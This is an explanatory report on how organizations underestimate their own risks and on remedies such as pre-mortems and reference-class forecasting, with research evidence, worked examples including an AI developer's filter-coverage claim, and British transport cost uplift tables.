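# Structured Challenge Against Optimism in Organizational Risk Self-Assessment

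## Why organizations underestimate their own risks

Risk self-assessment is an organization's own judgment of how much harm its activities could cause and how likely that harm is. A chemical company makes one before it opens a plant, and an AI developer makes one before it releases a new model. People tend to rate the risks of their own work too low, and since the 1970s psychologists, project planners and intelligence agencies have developed procedures to counter this. In this report, "structured challenge" means any planned procedure that makes people look for reasons why an assessment is wrong before the organization adopts it. Which procedure is worth the effort depends on why the rating was too low.

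A textbook project from the 1970s shows the problem. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had put together a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. He recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that after about a year of Friday meetings, he asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to hand in a finished draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent of the teams he knew of had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated the current team slightly below average, though minutes earlier he had written down an estimate of roughly two years.

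The team debated for a few minutes and then "carried on as if nothing had happened". The book took eight more years, and no school ever used it. Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke, so the story proves little about forecasting. But nobody in the room was lying or lacked the facts. Fox knew the record of other teams but had not connected it with his own estimate, and the decision stayed the same even after he did.

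### The planning fallacy and the inside view

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named this pattern the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department published in 1979. They attributed it to the way people use two kinds of information. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information describes how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of novels in general. People rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. Kahneman and Tversky noted that the fallacy often occurs even where planners are penalized for underestimating.

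Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is partly arithmetical. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out, the weather holds, and so on. If a project faces n independent setbacks, each with probability p, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With twenty setbacks at 5 percent each, the chance is 64 percent, although a planner who considers them one at a time can fairly dismiss each as unlikely. They argue that adding a safety margin seldom helps enough because the adjusted estimate stays too close to the original.

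Researchers later settled on the terms inside view, for judging a case from its own details, and outside view, for judging it from the record of similar cases. Those similar cases form a reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within the class is its base rate. In Fox's informal reference class, the base rate of failure was 40 percent. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, applied the distinction to organizations. They argued that decision makers treat each problem as unique, which makes them too cautious about gambles and too optimistic in their forecasts. If so, an organization can dislike risk and still take on a good deal of it, because its forecasts understate the risk.

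Optimism bias is the tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence warrants. The planning fallacy is a special case in which people underestimate the time, cost or risk of their own project despite knowing that similar ones went badly. Kahneman and Tversky's examples concerned time and cost. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) traces how researchers later extended the term "planning fallacy" to risks and benefits, and this broader sense is the one that matters for risk self-assessment.

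### What happens when researchers check the forecasts

The standard experiments are in Buehler, Griffin and Ross's *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). The researchers telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honors thesis and asked for three forecasts: a best guess, a date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis was submitted.

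| Forecast | Average days predicted | Average days taken | Share of students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

The averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so they understate the group's delays. More than half the students missed even their worst-case date. The forecasts were still informative, since students who predicted later dates tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77). Asking for a worst case made the forecasts less optimistic but no more accurate, with a typical miss of 23.2 days, against 22.6 for the best guesses. This suggests that telling people to be pessimistic when they write a risk assessment may not make it more accurate.

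Buehler and colleagues also tested whether the students were only trying to look good. They asked 104 other students about tasks they meant to finish within a week, and told some of them in advance that the researchers would compare forecasts with results. The warning made no difference. Students expected to need 5.8 days for academic work and took 10.7. On average, they were 74 percent certain of meeting their own forecasts, but they met only 37 percent of them.

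A further experiment recorded 78 students thinking aloud as they made a forecast. About 71 percent of their thoughts concerned plans for the task and how it would go, 3 percent concerned possible obstacles, and 1 percent concerned problems on earlier projects. When the students explained why an earlier project had run late, they tended to pick external, temporary causes specific to that occasion, so the explanations did not change their current forecast. This fits the inside-view explanation, although students who mentioned the past more often were not reliably better forecasters. The next experiment in the series provides stronger evidence, because the optimism disappeared once the researchers had students connect relevant past experience to the forecast they were making.

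*Backward planning*, a later paper on planning from the deadline toward the present, lists a series of studies that found the same underestimation in personal, academic and work tasks. No one seems to have repeated the thesis study exactly. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) could not reproduce a 2004 result in which students stopped being overconfident after listing reasons they might do poorly in an exam (*Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, a conference poster). That failed replication tested a remedy for the bias rather than the bias itself, but the remedy resembles several forms of structured challenge.

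Newer field data suggest that the bias is narrower than textbooks describe. Yu, Jiang and Liao (2026), in *Better Plans, Better Outcomes*, followed 252 computing students through five programming assignments. On the two assignments where students planned without help, their average estimate of working hours was off by only 0.05 hours, but they still started later than planned. On the other three, students saw a preview of the task and the times an earlier class had needed before they planned. The share whose plans closely matched what happened rose from 48 to 61.5 percent, and the average estimate became slightly too cautious, but late starts continued as before.

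*The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room* (Katt, Tawfik and colleagues, 2021) compared nine surgeons' time estimates with the actual times for 759 operations. The surgeons underestimated the total time in the room by 17.3 percent, but did not underestimate their own operating time. So people can be quite good at judging work they know in detail and still be too optimistic about what surrounds it. Much of a risk assessment concerns those surroundings, such as a contractor who skips a check or two safeguards that fail on the same day.

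All these studies measure lateness, and Buehler and colleagues distinguish estimates of time from predictions of whether an event will occur. Nobody has shown that a laboratory that underestimates how long its work will take will underestimate the risk of an explosion to the same degree. Absorption in the plan may distort both kinds of forecast, but this is an inference.

### Honest bias, conformity and strategic misrepresentation

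The thesis students had nothing to gain from a wrong date. They showed honest bias, which arises in a person's own thinking without that person noticing. Flyvbjerg observes that when researchers ask professional forecasters why their forecasts failed, they do not name optimism as a main cause. Technical knowledge does not reliably prevent this bias. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of the research, cites a study of web projects in which people in technical roles gave more optimistic estimates than people in non-technical roles. An honestly biased assessor needs better information, or a reason to use the information already at hand, and will presumably welcome both.

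Conformity leads people in groups to drop their doubts or keep them to themselves because everyone else seems to agree, so what they know never reaches the assessment. Buehler and colleagues remark that group judgments are often more extreme than those of individuals. Kahneman collected his team's estimates on paper because he thought a group should not begin with open discussion. The private estimates still clustered around two years. Pressure in the room that afternoon cannot have produced them, though a year of Fridays together might have. What happened next looks more like conformity. By Kahneman's account, no member was willing to spend six more years on a project with a 40 percent chance of failure, yet the group went on with it. He describes this as a lapse of rationality, without attributing it to conformity. Under either explanation, more data would not have helped, because the group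 already had the data. Where conformity is the cause, someone has to make disagreement easier to voice and harder to ignore.

Strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate understating of cost or risk to win approval. Flyvbjerg, who studies very large construction projects, quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why the engineers' cost estimates were always too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". A person in that position already knows the better number, so they learn nothing new from the record of similar projects, and a workshop on bias doesn't address their reason for understating the cost.

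Kahneman and Flyvbjerg argued over whether optimism or deception matters more, beginning in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2003. Flyvbjerg held that optimism explains bad forecasts mainly where political pressure is weak, and that deception explains them elsewhere. His side had argued that overruns had persisted for so long that honestly mistaken experts ought to have learned by now. Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo replied that people often fail to learn from their own mistakes, let alone from other people's. Both theories predict a long run of low estimates, so overrun figures alone cannot settle the matter. Flyvbjerg can add that practitioners admit to misrepresentation when researchers ask, and that most experiments on optimism used students with little at stake. Kahneman's side can reply that those students were too optimistic even though they had no budget to win.

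The two eventually agreed that both causes operate and that their relative importance depends on the stakes. In a small project that gets little attention from the top, honest optimism is probably the main cause. In a large one that a chief executive or minister is determined to have, Flyvbjerg expects misrepresentation to dominate, with optimism still present. He also cites an experiment in which people made to feel powerful underestimated how long a task would take by more than others did, so the two causes may reinforce each other. This view seems sensible, but it rests more on judgment than on measurement, because nobody has a good way to tell from a finished document whether its author was mistaken or deliberately misleading.

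Choosing among estimates can also produce a low figure, even when no estimator intended one. The software review describes the winner's curse, in which a client picks the most competitive bid rather than the most realistic one. If ten honest teams price the same job and the client chooses the lowest bid, that bid will probably be too low. Similarly, an organization that puts forward the most reassuring of several risk assessments will probably underestimate its risk.

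### Why rare catastrophes are the hard case

A student who misjudges the work on a thesis finds out within weeks, but people learn less from even this quick feedback than one would hope. In *"I'll Finish It This Week" And Other Lies* (2021), members of a research group logged their weekly plans for nine months. The four who took part throughout completed 47 percent of their tasks in the planned week during the first three months, 59 percent in the next three and 51 percent in the last three. Their estimates of working hours improved a little.

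Organizations get hardly any feedback on their estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose that a plant has a 1 percent chance of disaster each year, but its managers put the chance at 0.01 percent. The probability of ten years without a disaster is about 90 percent at the true rate and 99.9 percent at the managers' estimate. A decade without a disaster is therefore very weak evidence for either figure over the other, though the managers will feel vindicated. Near misses could teach them more, but people who explain their own late projects by temporary and specific causes may well explain near misses the same way.

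The assessor usually wants the project to proceed. The planning scholar Martin Wachs, quoted by Flyvbjerg, found in more than 25 years of research on transport forecasts that the firms making them often stand to gain if the project goes ahead. Honest assessors can also underestimate risk. Kahneman and Tversky warned that knowing a case in detail, or being intensely involved in it, makes it look unique and hides the relevance of other cases. This applies closely to the people who know a hazardous technology best, who normally write its risk assessment. The danger they have to rate is also abstract and distant, and the software review reports that practitioners judge such risks less accurately than concrete, near-future ones.

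Organizations also lack an outside number to check their risk ratings against. Invoices eventually show that a budget was too low, but if a disaster has not happened, there is no loss figure or market price to show that its risk was rated too low. Even a market might not correct the optimism. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 markets in which people had asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The markets were on Manifold, a website where users bet play money on future events and the price serves as a probability. Success came 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with a gap of 0.9 points in markets on outside events.

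Other traders did not correct the error. On the first day of trading, they pushed the prices of outside events down toward the base rate but moved the prices of personal goals up relative to those of outside events. Prices were not too high for outcomes the person would not want, such as falling ill. Much of the eventual correction came from the people whose goals were being traded. Their own trades supplied 38 percent of the movement toward the true outcome, compared with 9 percent for the creators of markets on outside events. In Buehler and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, observers were more pessimistic than the person doing the task and made more use of that person's past. Chen and colleagues' markets were thin, with a median of nine outside traders, and personal goals such as going to the gym are very different from industrial disasters. Still, the result suggests that outsiders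 add little when the party being assessed holds the information that would correct them, as is usually the case when someone tries to check a company's account of its own risks.

In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains why. This mainly targets honest bias, though it also gives people with unspoken doubts an excuse to voice them. Reference-class forecasting also targets honest bias, by replacing the inside view with the record of similar cases. *Curbing Optimism Bias and Strategic Misrepresentation in Planning* (2008) presents it as a way around deliberate understatement as well, which assumes that the forecaster cannot choose a flattering record. Devil's advocacy targets conformity by assigning someone to argue against the favored view, whatever that person believes. Red-teaming of assumptions has a separate group attack the premises and reasoning of an assessment.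 It targets errors that a whole team shares, and may also expose misrepresentation if the attackers do not answer to the people who want approval.

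## The pre-mortem: explaining a failure assumed to have happened

In a pre-mortem, the leader announces that the plan has already failed and asks the team what went wrong, rather than asking what might go wrong, as in an ordinary critique. The exercise can take less than an hour and needs only the people already working on the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein devised it more than 30 years ago and described it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), a short article in the *Harvard Business Review*.

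Klein's case for the pre-mortem starts from the doubts people keep to themselves. McDermott (2023), of the American research organization MITRE, describes how Klein demonstrated this at a training class. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. When he then asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands shot up, including McDermott's. McDermott had noticed the odd order of events but assumed that Klein must have a reason.

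The demonstration shows that people stay silent about their doubts. But they raised their hands in answer to a plain question, so better wording may be enough to bring out the doubts they already have, without a pre-mortem. Klein also wants the pre-mortem to make people look for problems they had not yet noticed.

### How a session runs

Klein's article describes the same basic steps as *The Pre-Mortem*, the US National Weather Service (NWS) summary of his 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*. The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), made up of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, explains several of these steps further in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017).

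1. Brief the plan. People who don't know the plan can only give generic reasons for its failure. EFCOG has a senior member of the project give the briefing and carry it past construction into the first period of operation, since a design can fail there too. It also suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who is more likely to question what the team takes for granted.
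2. Declare that the plan has failed. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and sees a complete, embarrassing disaster, but not its cause. Klein argues that people who worry about a plan usually go on assuming that it will work, which limits what they consider. The announcement removes that assumption. It also removes the hint, common in ordinary problem reviews, that nobody should find anything serious enough to stop the project.
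3. Have people write down reasons in silence. Klein allows about three minutes and EFCOG up to 20. The silence stops the most talkative person from setting the topic for everyone else. Klein particularly wants the reasons that people would normally think it impolitic to mention.
4. Collect the reasons in turn. The project manager reads out one reason, then each of the others adds a new one, and they keep going round until the lists are empty. If the first speaker read a whole list, the rest would have little left to contribute. Having the leader go first also shows that candor is safe, which is why a technology company described in McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* did it that way.
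5. Revise the plan. In Klein's article, the project manager does this alone after the session. In his book, the team deals with the two or three most worrying items at once and meets again about the others. EFCOG has the whole team propose remedies, because they may call for expertise from several departments. Each person can also stick three notes on the risks that worry them most, which gives a rough ranking.
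6. Revisit the list every three or four months. Some problems only start to show once work is under way, and a team that has recently reread its list may recognize them sooner.

EFCOG recommends holding the session early, because criticism feels less personal before people have committed themselves. Participants still need to know enough about the project to criticize it. For a risk assessment, the best time is probably after a full draft exists but before anyone has approved it.

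Klein gives two examples of problems raised in pre-mortems. One team was preparing algorithms for military planners of air campaigns. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would not fit easily on some laptops used in the field, so the software would take hours to run. The algorithm's developers already had a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In the other example, a senior executive said the project had "failed" because the team had too little time to make its business case before a company review. Nobody had mentioned time during the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

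Both stories come from the method's inventor, who presumably picked sessions that went well. In both, someone in the room already had the missing information, as Seymour Fox did on Kahneman's textbook team. A pre-mortem has no obvious way to supply facts that nobody present knows.

### Where the 30 percent comes from

Klein's article cites one paper in support of the method, *Back to the Future* (1989), by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to the article, the paper found that imagining an outcome has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30 percent. The researchers varied whether people treated an outcome as certain and whether they placed it in the past or the future, then counted the reasons people gave for it.

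In *The premortem*, Collins compares Klein's sentence with the original result. People who imagined that the event had certainly occurred gave about 30 percent more reasons than people who considered that it might occur. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of those reasons, so their work does not support Klein's word "correctly".

A count of reasons does not show how many of them describe real dangers. Suppose a team lists ten reasons why its project could fail, and four describe real dangers. A 30 percent increase gives it thirteen reasons. If all three new reasons describe real dangers, the team now knows of seven. If none do, it still knows of four, and the share of its list worth acting on has dropped from 40 to 31 percent.

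Later users have stretched the claim further. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) drops "correctly" but still describes a 30 percent gain in the ability to identify reasons. EFCOG describes a gain of up to 30 percent in the ability to identify risks. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study of how clinics help patients stop smoking, describes 30 percent better accuracy in identifying future outcomes. This last version treats the pre-mortem as a forecasting method, but nobody has shown that it is one.

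The 1989 result does support one detail of the procedure, presenting the failure as certain. On Collins's account, the gain depends on that certainty, so a leader who softens "the plan failed" to "suppose the plan might fail" probably loses that gain. A team that takes the failure as given also doesn't have to argue about how likely it is.

Looking back from the end of a project may itself affect predictions. In the four experiments in *Backward planning*, people who planned from the goal back to the present predicted later completion times than people who planned forward, which made their predictions less biased in the fourth experiment. But they worked back from a finished task, not a failure, so this is evidence about a related technique.

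### What the direct tests measured

A pre-mortem might lower people's confidence in a plan, give them more reasons to doubt it, give them better reasons, or make the plan turn out better. Organizations mostly care about how the plan turns out, but researchers have mostly measured confidence and the number of reasons people give. Collins rightly calls the academic literature "thin".

The best-known test of how a pre-mortem affects confidence is by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010). According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. Confidence fell about twice as far among students who did a pre-mortem as among those who listed pros and cons or cons alone. Veinott and colleagues attributed the larger drop both to treating the failure as certain and to focusing only on reasons for it. The students who listed only cons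 also focused on faults, so their smaller drop in confidence suggests that certainty has an effect of its own. Certainty may also explain why a pre-mortem could work even though Munnich and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of just listing reasons for doing poorly.

The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose again, most of all in the pre-mortem group. Some rebound is natural in the group whose confidence had fallen furthest, and fixing a plan's faults does justify more trust in it, but the students had only proposed fixes. An organization that measures confidence at the end of a session may be recording people's relief at having thought of remedies that nobody has carried out.

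In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott compared imagining failure with imagining success. They asked 53 students to evaluate a university's plan to respond to a possible security breach by giving everyone five days to change their email password. One group imagined that the plan had completely failed, another that it had completely succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Students rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after. Confidence fell most in the failure group, the only one that differed from the control group. The reported effect size was d = 0.81, or about four-fifths of a standard deviation. Researchers usually call that large, but the groups averaged fewer than 20 students, so the true effect could be much smaller.

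A second experiment by Keysor and colleagues, with 43 students, found no significant difference in confidence between those who did the pre-mortem alone and those who did it in groups. An experiment that small could detect only a large difference, so the result does not establish that group discussion is harmless.

Neither research team could tell whether the lower confidence was more accurate, because nobody carried out the plans. If a plan is sound, losing confidence in it is a mistake. A drop of 20 points on a confidence scale also doesn't translate into a probability of disaster. A pre-mortem gives people reasons why a plan might fail, but they still need another way to judge how likely the failure is.

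The evidence is mixed on whether the pre-mortem produces more reasons for failure than a serious alternative does. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared it with a worst-case exercise. When 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced statistically similar numbers of reasons and solutions. When 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, the two methods produced different kinds of reasons, so an organization with time for both might benefit from using both.

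Field records give much larger numbers, but their comparisons with other methods are much weaker. EFCOG reviewed 39 pre-mortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. Teams identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session, in sessions of about three hours. EFCOG states that other methods produce a fraction of this but gives no figures for them.

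EFCOG reports that project teams eventually entered 425 risks in their formal registers, and 313 of those, or 74 percent, had come from pre-mortems. Teams found the other 112 only when they went through their projects piece by piece, looking at design, permits, testing and so on. The pre-mortem came first, when the obvious risks had not yet been listed, so another method might have done as well in that position. The 112 are more informative because teams had missed them even after trying to explain a total failure, and the proportion of severe risks among them was about the same as in the pre-mortem lists. EFCOG suggests that the later reviewers knew more about their projects by then, or that their checklists gave them more focus.

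The main evidence that the pre-mortem produces better reasons for failure is an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes. They put 101 experienced program managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. All the teams received the same scenario, in which engineers take a torpedo that previously exploded only on contact and add a fuse that senses a nearby target. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes to the plan. A panel of senior faculty then scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. A risk counted as a "quality" risk only if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

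Pre-mortem teams identified significantly more quality risks and proposed more effective changes. They were also better at finding the unexpected and serious problems that people had missed in the historical case behind the scenario. That comparison is valuable because it checks the reasons against real events, which the 1989 experiment did not do. However, it rests on one scenario and, given the team sizes, between 17 and 25 teams.

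Only one of these experiments measured how well people then carried out a plan. In *Premortem light* (2016), student cadets in the US military's officer-training program worked in small teams on six unfamiliar challenges on an outdoor course. Each team used a shortened pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. The first report covered 48 cadets, and the full data set has 52. With the pre-mortem, teams made fewer errors, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no more time overall.

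This is encouraging, especially because each team was compared with itself and used an evaluation method in both conditions. If one condition had involved no method, any structured conversation might have looked effective. For example, *Tackling upcoming projects* (Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues, 2023) found that puzzle-solving teams seemed to do better after discussing how to succeed than after no discussion. But the cadets learned within minutes whether their plan had worked, unlike an organization assessing a rare catastrophe.

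A longer project gave a less encouraging result. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams with 68 members through a year of making video games. Each team held a pre-mortem early on, and the teams came up with an average of 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complex, with too many levels or branching storylines, yet few teams cut back their designs. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows whether they would have cut even less without the exercise. Still, it is clear that a team can identify its main problem and write down a remedy without changing its plan.

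This seems to be the most recent direct test with people. Veinott also worked on the lockdown and password experiments, and Klein co-authored the lockdown one, so much of the evidence comes from a small group of researchers that includes the method's inventor. The torpedo experiment is useful because it came from outside this group.

### Blaming causes outside one's control

Lower confidence can come with a worse explanation. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports three main studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. The researchers preregistered the main studies, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. In those studies, 937 people predicted NBA playoff results, 708 made fantasy football predictions, and 615 set themselves a health goal. Another 85 solved anagrams in the pilot. Some participants imagined a bad outcome and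 listed at least two reasons for it. Others did the same for a good outcome or one the researchers left open, and the rest did no exercise.

People who imagined failing became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined succeeding. They were also more likely to attribute the outcome to things outside their control, such as weather or bad luck, instead of their skill or effort. Psychologists call this self-serving attribution. The pre-mortem did not affect whether participants took a later chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction.

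Some of the excuses were probably true, since a basketball fan has no influence over the playoffs. People who imagine succeeding may also give themselves too much credit, so the comparison in *Problems with Premortems* does not show which group's explanation was more accurate. But people facing the same task should not need different theories for success and failure. Buehler and colleagues' students similarly blamed their past delays on external, temporary causes. Imagining a future failure seems to prompt the same excuse.

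A pre-mortem can leave out the organization's own conduct, which is a serious weakness when that conduct is the most likely cause of a disaster. Suppose the managers of a chemical plant hold a pre-mortem on a toxic leak. They list an earthquake, sabotage and a defective valve from a supplier. All three are plausible, everyone leaves less confident, and the session feels like a success. But nobody has written that the managers postponed maintenance twice to meet a production target. They can insure against an earthquake or accept the risk, but if they admit to the postponed maintenance, somebody has to spend money or stop production.

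It is uncertain how far the result applies to organizations, because Gandhi and colleagues studied individuals explaining their own results. In a mixed team, an engineer may blame the sales department and a salesperson may blame the engineers, so together they would cover much of what the organization did. A close-knit team might instead agree to blame outsiders. Klein's article describes a session on a billion-dollar environmental project in which executives named causes both inside the organization and outside it. One attributed the imagined failure to a loss of interest after the chief executive retired, and another blamed a government agency for revising its policies.

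A leader can follow every outside cause with the question "What did we do, or fail to do, that allowed this to cause so much harm?" The version of the exercise that McDermott recommends ends similarly, with everyone taking two minutes to write down what they can personally do to reduce the chance of a fiasco. Both ideas are sensible and take little time. But neither appears to have been tested against this bias, and the finding that people took no more action after a pre-mortem is a reason for caution.

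### From a vague reason to a checkable one

A hypothetical AI developer is drafting a risk report, a periodic document in which a developer states how much catastrophic risk its systems pose and why. The company runs a filter, a separate program that checks requests to its AI model and blocks requests for help with biological weapons. In the draft, the company states that the filter covers all users and, partly for that reason, rates the risk of such misuse as very low.

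The leader of the pre-mortem goes through the draft and then announces that it is next June, that a customer has received weeks of detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, and that none of the requests reached the filter. This scenario is narrower than Klein's, in which a whole project fails spectacularly, because the team is testing a single claim. A failure in which the requests reached the filter but it did not detect the danger would need a separate round.

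The first reasons people read out are vague. One person has written that the filter failed, another that a clever attacker got around it, and a third that communication was poor. McDermott tells leaders to push past answers like "budget, time, or management", and these three are no better. Nobody could check them this week, and the answer about the attacker also puts all the blame on an outsider. So the leader asks which requests got past the filter, by what route, and what the company had done to leave that route open.

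| Reason as first written | Reason after follow-up questions | How to check it | What would contradict the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter failed | Requests that arrive through a partner's cloud service skip the filter unless someone switches it on for each new contract | For one week, compare the requests served on each route with the requests the filter logged | A route where the filter logged fewer requests than the model served |
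| A clever attacker got around it | The company exempts test accounts from the filter, and nobody closes them when contractors leave | List every exempt account and its current owner | Any exempt account that still works |
| Communication was poor | The sales team can open a new route without telling the safety team | Look for the safety team's approval of the last ten routes opened | An unapproved route with no filter |

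Suppose the model served 40 million requests that week and the filter logged 38.8 million. The missing 1.2 million, or 3 percent, all came through one partner's cloud service. The company can no longer say the filter covers all users. It can switch the filter on for that route and count again, or correct the claim and reconsider the risk rating that depended on it.

Writing "97 percent of requests" would be accurate, but it would not justify leaving the rating almost unchanged. Someone who wants help with a weapon has a reason to look for the unfiltered route, so the other 3 percent of traffic could carry far more than 3 percent of the risk. Even if the two counts had matched, the company would have learned only that the filter saw every request that week, not how many dangerous ones it recognized.

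The arithmetic is simple, and the engineer who knew about the partner's route could have raised it at any meeting. But real developers can also find gaps in their safeguards late, and a claim about "all users" gives nobody a particular reason to count. Once the reason is specific, the leader can assign the check to a named person, with a deadline before the report is approved. Otherwise the company could end up like most of the game teams, which made a good list but didn't change their plan.

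## Reference-class forecasting: correcting an estimate from the record of similar cases

A pre-mortem can help a team identify what might go wrong, but it doesn't show how much to add to an estimate as a result. In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster corrects the new estimate by how far similar projects missed theirs, without having to predict what will go wrong this time. Governments use the method mainly for the cost of roads and railways, where records show both the forecast and the final bill, so most of the evidence on it is about cost estimates.

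### How to calculate the uplift

The calculation starts from cost overrun, which is actual cost divided by estimated cost, minus 1. A railway estimated at £100 million that costs £130 million has an overrun of 30 percent. Both figures must be in the same year's prices, or inflation will look like overrun. The standard procedure comes from *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004), written for the UK Department for Transport.

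1. Choose the class. The forecaster collects completed projects that resemble the new one. The class has to be broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. Flyvbjerg asked for at least ten projects. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) treats fewer than 20 as too few.
2. Build the distribution. The forecaster works out the overrun of every project in the class and sorts the results by size.
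3. Choose an acceptable chance of overrun. A ministry with many projects may accept 50 percent, because savings on some will help pay for overruns on others. An organization with a single project and no reserve might accept only 10 or 20 percent.
4. Read off the uplift, the percentage to add to the estimate. For a 20 percent chance of overrun, the uplift is the 80th percentile of the distribution, meaning the overrun that 80 percent of past projects did not exceed.

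The formula is then:

corrected estimate = base estimate × (1 + uplift at the chosen percentile)

If the new project is typical of its class, its final cost has an 80 percent chance of staying within an estimate corrected at the 80th percentile. The base estimate must exclude any reserve for risk, or the forecaster counts the same risk twice.

The Department for Transport's 2020 figures below are for projects at final approval. The averages leave out the top and bottom 5 percent of projects.

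| Class | Projects | Median overrun | Average overrun | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 | 19% | 30% | 60% |
| Roads | 977 | 16% | 22% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 117 | 20% | 28% | 62% |
| Buildings | 149 | 13% | 44% | 84% |
| IT | 5,303 | 0% | 42% | 50% |

For a railway with a base estimate of £200 million, the median uplift of 19 percent gives a budget of £238 million, and the 80th-percentile uplift of 60 percent gives £320 million. Cutting the chance of an overrun from 50 to 20 percent therefore adds £82 million to the budget.

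The official guidance contains an error in one of its examples. In 2004 the rail uplift at the 80th percentile was 57 percent, which raises a £300 million metro budget to £471 million, but the guidance gives £504 million. That total matches an uplift of 68 percent, the figure for a 10 percent chance of overrun, so someone probably read the wrong point on the curve.

Forecasters can also use the curve in reverse, to find out how safe a fixed budget is. Bartlett, Budzier and colleagues give an example for England's public housing agency in *Optimism Bias and Contingency at Homes England*. A project has a base estimate of £100 million, and its funders will pay no more than £110 million. In the example's reference class, only 35 percent of projects stayed within a 10 percent overrun, so the funders are accepting a 65 percent chance of going over budget. Raising the chance of staying within budget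 to 50 percent would require £125 million, which the funders can still refuse to pay.

### When the case itself carries information

An uplift treats the new project as typical, although the forecaster may have good reason to think it isn't. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman gives the example of guessing the height of a woman from New York. The best guess is the average for women in the city. If the forecaster then learns that her son plays center for his high school basketball team, the guess should go up by an amount that depends on how well a son's position on a team predicts his mother's height.

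Lovallo and Kahneman turned this idea into a procedure in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2003. As Collins, in *The outside view*, relates, it has five steps. The forecaster selects a class, works out the distribution of its outcomes, makes an intuitive prediction, judges how predictable such cases are, and corrects the prediction. The correction is:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

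Here r is the correlation between intuitive predictions and actual outcomes in cases of this kind, which is 0 if predictions are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. Suppose a film executive expects a new film to take $95 million, similar films have averaged $40 million, and r is 0.6. The corrected estimate is $40 million + 0.6 × $55 million = $73 million. If r were 0.2, the corrected estimate would be $51 million.

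The study notes in Knowt's *Delusions of Success* give $62 million for the same example because they move the guess 60 percent of the way toward the average, which reverses the correct weights. With r at 1, this method would give $40 million and discard a perfect prediction.

Even the right version of the formula can fail when a whole group is too optimistic. The thesis students in Buehler and colleagues' study predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, with a correlation of 0.77 between prediction and result. For the average prediction, the formula gives 55.5 + 0.77 × (33.9 − 55.5), or about 38.9 days, which is still more than two weeks too early. The error remains large because the high correlation gives a lot of weight to predictions that were too optimistic on average.

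One solution is to measure each prediction against the average prediction instead of the average outcome. A student with an average prediction would then get a forecast of 55.5 days. Like an uplift, this requires a record of predictions as well as outcomes. An organization that records only outcomes can calculate a base rate, but it can't tell how optimistic its forecasters are.

### The Edinburgh tram and the British uplifts

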